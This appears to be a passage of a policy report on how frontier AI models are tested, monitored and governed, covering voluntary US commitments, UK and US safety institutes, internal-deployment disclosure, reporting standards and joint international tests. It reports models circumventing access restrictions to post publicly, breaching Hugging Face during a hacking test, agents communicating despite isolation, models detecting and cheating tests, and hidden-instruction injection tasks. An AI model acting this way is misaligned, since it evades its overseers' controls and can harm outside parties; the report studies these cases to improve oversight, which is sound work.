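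Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own models, did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on its text. Even if every signatory complied, the Accord would not cover two of the largest American technology companies.

In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table pairs the Accord's four commitments with the dates in the White House statement, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

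| Commitment | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal team to check the controls | Form the team | No further step |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hire an auditor | No further step |
| Independent board committee | No step | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

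Companies can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may also start before there is much to audit, since the minimum standards are not due until a month later. None of these steps commits a company to publish its auditor's findings.

All of this remains voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text leaves room for governments to eventually turn the measures into law.

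If all six companies hire competent auditors and give them good access, they will have gone further than most had before, and more than a year before Illinois law requires its first audits. The task force can also put pressure on them in private. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told companies in October to report incidents. But the Accord gives officials no right to test a model, and a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no fine.

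### What CAISI and UK AISI can do

CAISI's testing depends on agreements with developers. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. Without a law requiring evaluations, CAISI cannot compel developers to give it access to a model. One proposed law, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

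CAISI also has a limited role in the new federal scheme. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, while the standards institute is one of several bodies the lead agencies consult. That arrangement suits a classified cyber test, but it is less suited to building public confidence in the results, because the NSA has far more reason than a standards body to keep its methods secret.

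CAISI and the office that enforces export controls are both part of the Commerce Department, so a developer could worry that cooperating openly with voluntary tests will give the government evidence for a compulsory order. In the Fable 5 case, the developer invited the government to test the model, launched it, and still had to withdraw it three days later. The evidence came from Amazon, however, so the case does not show that the developer's cooperation was used against it. Clear rules about how officials may use test results would make early cooperation less risky for developers.

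The public usually learns less from CAISI than from its British counterpart. Readers know CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from one sentence in Anthropic's announcement, which leaves out what the testers tried and how often they succeeded. CAISI could have published those details in a short report without describing a working jailbreak.

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. It can download an open-weight model once it is released, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release or with the safeguards off.

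The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes detailed results for named models. For example, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it finished 22 steps on average. These results show that the model sometimes succeeds but often gets stuck, which a label such as "high risk" would not convey.

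### Did UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release?

The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November 2026, but the results were not public until two weeks after the launch.

It is less clear whether the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy network before OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not give dates for the runs, and publishing the two models' results together does not show that the older one was tested before launch. The institute had, however, examined GPT-6 Astra's alignment for OpenAI's system card.

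UK AISI's test shows what a government institute can contribute. The institute had no product to sell and gave three OpenAI models the same demanding task, so it could show that the two Astra models had an ability GPT-5.6 Sol lacked. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. According to Constantin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

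That advice would have been more useful before 17 November. The institute might have published a brief warning on launch day, although it would have needed time to check its results. The delay did less harm than it could have, because the public version had its safeguards on.

The institute could not have stopped the launch, whatever it found. OpenAI had itself rated the model Critical, so the British results probably confirmed what the company believed. It would be harder if OpenAI considered a model safe and the institute considered it dangerous. The institute could then warn the company, advise ministers or publish its findings, but OpenAI would still decide whether to release the model.

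The institute might have had time to try the same attack with the safeguards on if it had been given even part of the 30 days that the American scheme allows. That test would have shown how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability an ordinary customer could use.

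## What goes unexamined as a result?

Most outside tests of a frontier model take place shortly before its public release, as did UK AISI's four days of testing on GPT-6.2 Astra. By then the developer has trained the model, run its own tests and often let staff use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argued that testing at this stage is too late to deal with some of the most serious risks.

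Testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars, toys and medicines. A powerful AI model can also harm outsiders before its developer releases it. Thieves could steal its parameters, an employee could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens need strict security long before anyone uses the results, and METR wanted similar rules for AI models that could help build biological weapons or automate AI research.

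METR still considered testing before release necessary, but it also asked developers to forecast a model's abilities and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. Models need separate protection against theft, because a stored copy is still worth stealing even if the developer stops using the model immediately.

Much of this was a warning about future models, but in July 2026 OpenAI described a real, mild case in which nobody was hurt. It was testing an unreleased internal model on a public contest in training small language models, and had told the model to post its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions called for a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked outside access, then posted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already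 seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, so the model had affected work outside the company.

### Staff may get a model before outsiders have tested it

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI reported that outside safety tests finished after broad internal deployment, meaning normal use by many teams. Meta reported that its outside tests finished before that point, and named Apollo Research and Irregular among its testers. Z.ai had not commissioned any outside tests.

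As precautions, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as near-final ones. But if a tester had found a serious flaw in the last few days of testing, many teams would already have been working with the model. Meta's order is safer, although a test on an early version can miss abilities that appear later. A developer could avoid both problems by having outsiders run a short test before wide internal use and a longer one before release.

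OpenAI acknowledged in the same survey that a model that is very good at hacking could plausibly succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. OpenAI's written policies only partly cover these risks. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and then only for risks from a model getting around oversight.

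OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written policy to notify outside authorities if tests put a model above its own "unacceptable-risk" threshold. Under its framework, Google aims to share such information with governments when the risk to public safety is serious. Without a firm duty to notify, a model too dangerous to release could stay in use inside a company while officials knew little about it. California's periodic summaries of internal risk should help, but they depend on what the developer has assessed.

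### What companies could disclose about internal use

California's law and the EU Code both call for some information about internal use, but neither specifies the details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of what to disclose. The list applies to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining computer systems, even if the public can also use it. This scope is sensible because a publicly available model may have far more access inside its developer than any customer would give it.

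The list covers four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to public ones, how it scores on a few tests of AI research, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to such models.
- **Use:** which tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to make the model fool its monitors.
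- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

The most useful item on the list may be the share of training changes that an expert reviews, because a misaligned model that helps train its successor could pass on a fault that tests of the successor miss. But a company could report 100% even if one engineer glanced at hundreds of changes a day, so a reader would also need to know how the review works, which the list includes.

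Publishing some of these figures would help competitors. A sudden shift in computing power could reveal a new training run, or push rivals to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive figures to regulators or trusted outsiders. They suggest reporting new benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

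Anthropic has already shown that a developer can disclose some information about its internal use of models. It reported that staff using Mythos Preview estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity. It also let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring, and the researcher found several new vulnerabilities. Outside testing would still be needed even with better reports on internal use, because a company cannot disclose weaknesses it does not know about.

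### The Hugging Face breach

The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards for the test and relied on isolation to keep the models off the internet. The two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, were trying to solve the test and had not been told to attack Hugging Face.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
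|---|---|
| 8 July | The models reached the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containing the incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

The models were on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI detected the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal service that the models had been misusing had already failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

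OpenAI reported that the breach did not affect its customers' data, and the models involved lacked protections that its public products have. These are fair reasons not to expect ChatGPT to behave the same way. They are less reassuring about the safety of testing, because measuring a model's full ability requires removing some of those protections.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one the chief scientist at Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to examine the models' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on tasks, had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

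The investigators had a good deal of access by the end. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of records in mid-August, after they pointed out gaps in the records they had. Except where METR notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune says OpenAI's request was limited to 7 to 13 July. Both periods ended six days before OpenAI detected the activity. The public therefore has an independent account of how the models behaved, but must rely largely on OpenAI to explain why it took so long to notice.

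The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, including what in a model's training led to the behaviour. Ideally, it wants independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it.

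### OpenAI's rules since the breach

Under its November rules, OpenAI treats training and internal use as dangerous in themselves. Several separate barriers now keep frontier training off the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. According to 日本時事新聞, staff who use a new model outside the isolated research environment get the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public.

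OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails, which is a good design because a fault in the shutdown system should not leave the model running.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection.

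Detection time had fallen from 11 days in July to 15 minutes in September. Most of the remaining delay came from deciding to stop, and the 35 seconds are counted only from that decision. OpenAI now stops work automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which should remove most of the delay in similar cases. For behaviour that is harder to classify, a person may still have to decide whether to stop.

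OpenAI says it will investigate failures of its safeguards even when they cause no harm, and disclose them where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's internal safety advisers settle disagreements. These rules are stricter than California's definition of a reportable incident, but they apply only to OpenAI, which can change them. The outside assessors it let in in November will examine its monitoring, so readers may eventually not have to rely only on the company's own description.

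### Open-weight models after release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep examining it after launch. OpenAI looks for customers who use its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and can combine evidence from several accounts. This does not work for copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, because the developer cannot see their requests.

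An open-weight model needs more demanding testing before release. Testers have to retrain the model to remove its refusals and give it good tools, as a determined user could do later. The developer then has to decide whether to permanently accept the level of danger they find.

Open release makes independent research much easier. Anyone with enough computing power can study the parameters for months, without a developer's permission or a non-disclosure agreement. But attackers get the model on the same day as researchers. Giving outside testers the parameters a few weeks before everyone else would keep most of the benefit and leave time to act on a serious finding.

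### Changes that tests do not cover

Closed models can also differ from the version that was tested. Google told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had made "very minor" training changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests. It chose the answer saying that its documentation described the changes, but added that the 3.1 Pro model card did not mention them. Google describes such changes in its fuller reports on new flagship models, and it did not count 3.1 Pro as one.

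The changes were probably harmless, but Google alone decided that they were minor and that the model did not need a fuller report. Google could have added one sentence to the card saying that the released version was slightly different. A short rerun of the most important tests would have given readers some evidence that the difference did not matter.

How people use a model can change its abilities even if its parameters stay the same. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company cites such large set-ups as a reason for stricter controls on research. As with Grok 4.20, a single agent's results are a weak guide to what a group could do.

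Other gaps, such as the missing manipulation results at OpenAI and Meta, come from the choice of which risks to test. Google's experiment gives outsiders some idea of how persuasive Gemini is, but they have no comparable result for GPT-5.5.

### Three models under different rules

GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 show how these gaps combine. OpenAI is based in California and signed the Accord. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French, and people can download both models. The table compares the checks each model went through before release.

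| Model | Must happen | May happen | Does not happen, or is unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, closed | Tests by OpenAI and, with two exceptions, by outsiders under EU rules; a public summary of results under California law | Tests by UK AISI, CAISI or the NSA | Government approval; an outside audit of whether OpenAI followed its framework |
| DeepSeek V4, open-weight | A Chinese assessment of the public chatbot, mainly for content; tests by DeepSeek if the model is above the EU threshold and on the EU market | Tests by outsiders whom DeepSeek invites | Public results on weapons or cyberattacks; named outside testers |
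| Mistral Large 3, open-weight | If the model is above the EU threshold, tests by Mistral and, with the same exceptions, by outsiders, plus a confidential report to the AI Office | Tests by the European Commission, or by UK AISI if Mistral agrees | Public results on weapons or cyberattacks; named outside testers |

Suppose all three models could break into a well-defended company network. The public would learn of Astra's ability on launch day from OpenAI's system card. For Mistral Large 3, perhaps only the AI Office would know. For DeepSeek V4, outsiders might find out only after people had downloaded the model.

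DeepSeek and Mistral may run tests that they do not publish, and nothing here shows that either company's model has Astra's abilities. The comparison concerns what others can know before release, which is very little for DeepSeek V4. No law requires an outsider to test any of the three models before the developer's own staff use them widely.

### What would common rules leave unsolved?

Common rules could close many of these gaps by requiring every developer to test for the same risks, check models before wide internal use, and disclose later changes. They could also give evaluators more time and better access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that several testers often share one connection with strict limits on use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced such problems to voluntary access, which requires evaluators to stay on good terms with the companies.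 A legal right to test would reduce that dependence.

Other problems would remain even if every country adopted the same rules. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat in tests and detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a compulsory test as easily as a voluntary one. A common test might make this worse, since models would have more chances to learn to recognise it. Apollo Research tested a Meta model for this awareness, but finding it does not show how the model would behave when it did not detect a test.

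Good tests are also expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cyber benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. Governments could share that cost, but they would need new flaws as software companies fixed the old ones.

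A shared list of tests would also miss some failures, as OpenAI's own tests did with its model for long tasks, so developers would still need to watch how models behave in limited use and be ready to stop them.

Earlier testing would help with some of these dangers, but it also has risks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could cause damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. But a rule requiring every developer to test hacking ability with safeguards disabled would create more opportunities for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, unless it also set a standard for isolating the models.

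## Could tests and reports follow a common standard?

A common standard could cover how developers describe their tests, how testers run them, or both. Descriptions are easier to standardize because a developer can describe almost any test clearly without changing it, whereas the best way to draw out a model's abilities differs between models and changes from year to year. The most detailed proposals therefore deal with reporting, while most work on test methods is voluntary guidance.

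### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team, which included staff from METR and SecureBio, consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 items in six groups. A reviewer gives one point for each item that a system card fully covers and half a point for partial coverage. The team also wrote a three-page template, because company staff often prepare system cards in a hurry before a launch.

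All the information has to be in the system card itself. A developer would get no credit for human scores that appear only in a paper by the benchmark's designers. This matters because developers sometimes change a public test. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice set of laboratory questions into an open-ended one to make it harder, so comparing the model's results with human scores from the original version would have been misleading.

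As an example of how the list works, the table compares STREAM's main items with the figures already given for OpenAI's multiple-choice test of GPT-6 Astra on biological weapons. It also shows what else a reader would need to interpret those figures.

| STREAM group | Main items to report | What the figures supply | What a reader would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat in question; scores that would point to danger or safety; a sample question and answer | Practical knowledge about biological weapons; a threshold of 80% | The kind of attacker OpenAI had in mind; whether it chose 80% before the test; a sample question |
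| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions; quality checks; method of grading | 60 multiple-choice questions; the treatment of refusals | Who wrote the answer key and who reviewed it |
| Elicitation | Exact model version; active safeguards; methods for drawing out ability | About 16 refusals | The version, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | Average or best score; number of runs; uncertainty; results under other conditions | 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct | The number of runs and the margin of error |
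| Human comparison | Who took the test, how they did and under what conditions, or why there is no comparison | Nothing | Experts' scores, or a reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation | Conclusion about risk; evidence that would overturn it; forecasts; time for review before release; disagreements | Which side of the threshold each score falls on | How long staff had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed |

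If the 60 questions are a random sample of those OpenAI might have asked, Astra's score of 63% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, so bad luck with the questions probably does not explain why it fell short of the 80% threshold. The upper bound of 90% has a margin of about 8 points and stays above the threshold. The treatment of refusals therefore affects the verdict more than chance does.

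STREAM also requires a developer to explain how much a score proves. A poor result on an easy test can be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, while a good result may only mean that the developer needs to test further. Astra's 90% leaves open the possibility that the model could guide a novice to a weapon, but does not show that it could.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could get full marks under STREAM for a badly designed test, as long as it described the test honestly. The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmarks, so it would not be enough for a human uplift trial or for Anthropic's work with biologists. They think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks.

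STREAM is still a voluntary proposal, and neither the EU Code nor the US state laws require developers to use it. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared STREAM with reports that three developers released in spring 2025, before the standard existed. The paper notes that several developers already share many details with government institutes, and argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

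### Audit cards

Outside assessments have a similar reporting problem. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes a checklist for describing the conditions an assessor worked under, such as how much computing power it had, which data it could see and whether anyone reviewed its findings. The paper uses "audit" broadly, so the checklist also applies to an outside test of a single model.

A card for METR's November assessment of Anthropic would mostly list conditions that METR disclosed anyway. Cards would help more with testers who disclose little. On a standard form, readers would easily notice a blank space where Google's outside testers should be named.

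Audit cards are also only a proposal, but starting in 2028 Illinois will require auditors of large developers to disclose conflicts of interest, which is part of the idea.

### Guidance on running tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes developers' emerging practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It says developers' methods differ for several reasons, including limited resources, the abilities they expect a model to have and how they plan to release it. Some of these differences are justified, such as the extra testing that an open-weight model needs. Limited resources are a weaker excuse, because a small safety team does not make a model less dangerous.

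The EU has gone further than guidance by requiring companies that sign its Code of Practice to show that their tests have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that a flaw in the set-up did not cause the result, that the result also holds outside the test, and that someone else could reproduce it. These requirements are demanding, but companies still have to work out how to meet them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* offers advice for each stage of a test, from design to documentation, and covers both benchmarks and human uplift trials.

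Paskov and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the EU create a permanent task force to set standards for these evaluations and update them as risks change. The task force, which is still only a proposal, would turn the Code's broad terms into specific methods. Companies otherwise interpret those terms for themselves.

Britain's programme is newer and covers more of a model's life cycle. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices and that risks now emerge during development. The institute plans to work with developers on better practices. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reports that the programme addresses gaps in training and evaluation. If it succeeds, developers would follow shared practices before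 release, when most outside testers have not yet seen the model.

UK AISI says its work could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements. Some British legislators may want to go further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published in November, lists pre-release safety evidence and controls on internal deployment among the gaps in British regulation.

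### The international network's guide

Government institutes from nine countries and the EU have agreed on more specific advice. Their group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya belong to it, but China does not. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the group's first guide to best practice. It is a voluntary guide for outside evaluators and builds on an earlier American document from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

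The guide separates how a model produces its answers from how testers score them. Testers comparing two models should always score the answers by the same rules, but they may need to give each model different prompts and settings to find the most it can do. For example, a rule that every developer must use the longest reasoning mode would have understated Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability in Google's cyber tests.

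The guide also recommends that testers adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the questions and report the model's score only on the remaining 20–30%, which they do not look at beforehand. This prevents them from tailoring the prompts to the questions used for the score. The split works well for a large benchmark, but dividing OpenAI's set of 60 biology questions this way would leave only 12 to 18 for the final score, with a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. The guide sensibly treats the percentages as a rule of thumb.

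The guide covers automatically graded questions, mainly about ability. It leaves out many of the most important frontier tests, including human uplift trials, tests of safeguards and tests of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). It therefore gives little direct help with an experiment like UK AISI's Zero Energy network. The international network plans to give agents particular attention next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

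### Joint tests by government institutes

Members of the same network have tried running tests together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described a first trial on one model, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. A second exercise examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

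The third exercise was the most ambitious. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. The United States did not take part, although the cyber tests used software from CAISI. The participants were studying how to test agents, so they did not name the models they used.

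#### Language and scoring

Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each faced 156 tasks in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data.

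A pass meant that the agent behaved safely. The larger model passed 46% of the time on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. English did slightly better overall, but only because of the larger model. A tester therefore cannot estimate safety in Hindi by subtracting a few points from an English result.

The scoring method also made a large difference. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people graded it independently. One model's grades differed from the people's in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The automatic graders were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the people. In one task, the automatic graders classified a user's request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

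Even the definition of a pass can mislead. On some harmless tasks, an agent failed if it could not operate its tools, so an unskilled agent could appear less safe than a skilled one that was no safer.

The differences between languages are fairly weak evidence because each model had only one run per language, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks, and translation errors broke some of the tools. The graders' mistakes are a firmer finding because they were large and appeared in every language. Two companies could use identical questions and still publish results that can't be compared, just because they chose different graders.

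#### Settings

UK AISI led the cyber half of the testing. With the EU AI Office and Australia, it ran two models on 40 hard hacking challenges from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

| What the institutes changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Set of challenges | The largest effect of all; Cybench was much harder |
| Wording of the instructions | No significant effect |
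| Removal of one tool | No significant effect |
| Higher temperature, which makes answers more random | Lower for one model, no clear change for the other |
| Token limit raised from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no improvement |
| More attempts per task | Less uncertainty up to about five attempts, little gain after that |

Doubling the token limit on Cybench barely helped one model, even though it had hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, because it had been spending its tokens on unproductive approaches. Repeated attempts were more informative. On Intercode, the two models each succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half of the tasks (49% and 57%), so a single attempt could easily have given the wrong impression.

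On this evidence, a common standard should specify the tasks and the grading before the exact wording of prompts. But the institutes tested only two models on short challenges, and settings such as prompt wording may matter more for stronger models on longer tasks.

### Accepting another country's test

Under mutual recognition, two jurisdictions accept each other's tests instead of repeating them. Suppose the EU's AI Office accepted UK AISI's network test of GPT-6.2 Astra as part of the evidence OpenAI must provide under the AI Act, and Britain accepted the AI Office's tests in return. OpenAI would have fewer tests to support, and both bodies could use the time saved to examine dangers that neither had tested for, which would help when skilled testers are scarce.

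Officials can accept a foreign test in place of their own only if both cover the same danger. China's pre-launch assessment of forbidden content could not replace a test of whether a model helps with weapons. Officials also need to know how the foreign tester ran the test, including details it did not publish, and they may want to add tests in their own language.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for American law, offers one way to handle differences in strictness. A company that met federal requirements would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, but states could still demand more. Countries could apply the same principle to each other by accepting a foreign test for the requirements it covers and asking only for what is missing.

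Some governments have begun to cooperate on AI standards and testing. In June 2026 South Korea signed a memorandum on AI standards with Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada, under which they plan joint workshops and guidance, according to Haberler's *Güney Kore, yapay zeka standardizasyonunda işbirliği için 4 ülkeyle mutabakat zaptı imzaladı* (2026). Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) also jointly tested whether agents expose sensitive data during routine use, when nobody is attacking them. Such cooperation could build the trust that mutual recognition needs, but a joint test does not commit either country to accept the other's future results.

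South Korea also hopes to test models for countries that do not trust each other. *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) reports on the idea that a third country or an international body could test the models if the United States and China cannot directly verify each other's systems. The idea is attractive, but American and Chinese developers would have to trust Korean testers with unreleased models, and the hard part would be persuading both governments to accept the results.

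*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could shape common standards: the countries that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, a group that includes both the United States and China, and a globally inclusive one. A small group of allies would probably agree sooner, but its standard would have little effect on DeepSeek or Alibaba unless China also adopted it.

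### Would a fixed standard make testing worse?

Standards can preserve bad methods as well as good ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature". In March 2025 UK AISI's director said people should not expect mature standards for current applications while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) says that formal standards for AI risk management predate general-purpose models and change less often than developers' own frameworks.

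The joint cyber test illustrates the danger. Allowing more than 2.5 million tokens barely helped, so a committee that read the results might have set the limit there. UK AISI later allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens in its network tests. A developer that kept to the 2.5 million limit could have met the standard and still badly underestimated its model's capabilities.

This is a strong objection to fixing the details of a test, but a much weaker objection to a reporting standard. A rule requiring developers to publish their token limit would still have worked, and would have shown readers that the limit was too low. Standards can also expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and a committee could apply the same rule to a test method.

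#### Publishing dangerous details

STREAM lets developers withhold material that could help attackers. A developer can black out most of a sample question, leaving just enough to show how difficult it is. It can also leave out other hazardous details without losing credit, provided that an independent body, such as a government institute, confirms in the system card that it has seen them. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute similarly recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods but keep hazardous datasets and jailbreak techniques private.

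This answers most of the objection, but readers would learn little from a confirmation as brief as CAISI's on Claude Fable 5's safeguards. An institute that vouches for a hidden test should at least list which parts it checked and whether it found any problems.

#### Training to the test

Companies already tailor models to popular benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found developers trying several versions of a model to get a high score, and they warn that something similar could happen with safety tests. On dangerous-capability tests, developers usually benefit from a low score. A developer could get one by training its model to refuse the standard questions or answer them incorrectly, while leaving the rest of its dangerous knowledge intact.

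Private questions make this harder, especially if testers replace them regularly. But a developer that runs the test itself sees the questions, so an outside tester has to keep some of them. That tester would also need a helpful-only version of the model to rule out learned refusals.

#### Shared blind spots

If two testers each have a 20% chance of missing a particular danger, and they work independently with different methods, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If they use the same questions, prompts and grader, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that both miss it could be close to 20%. For example, if every developer used one of the lenient graders from the joint exercise, the whole industry could overlook the same unsafe behaviour, and the developers' matching results would wrongly seem to confirm each other.

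A sensible standard would therefore have a small common core and leave the rest to the testers. For audits, Brundage and colleagues want a standard process but would let auditors choose specific methods and change the scope as problems emerge. The network's guide also suggests combining automated tests with other kinds.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra are a good argument for leaving testers free to use their own methods alongside a common core. OpenAI's own set-up led to a successful attack on a fully protected browser, while Irregular's more restricted tests produced no comparable success. If the standard had allowed only Irregular's method, OpenAI might never have found the attack. If both testers had also run a common core of tasks with the same scoring, readers could have seen how much of the difference came from the set-up.

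## Who could check every developer by the same rules?

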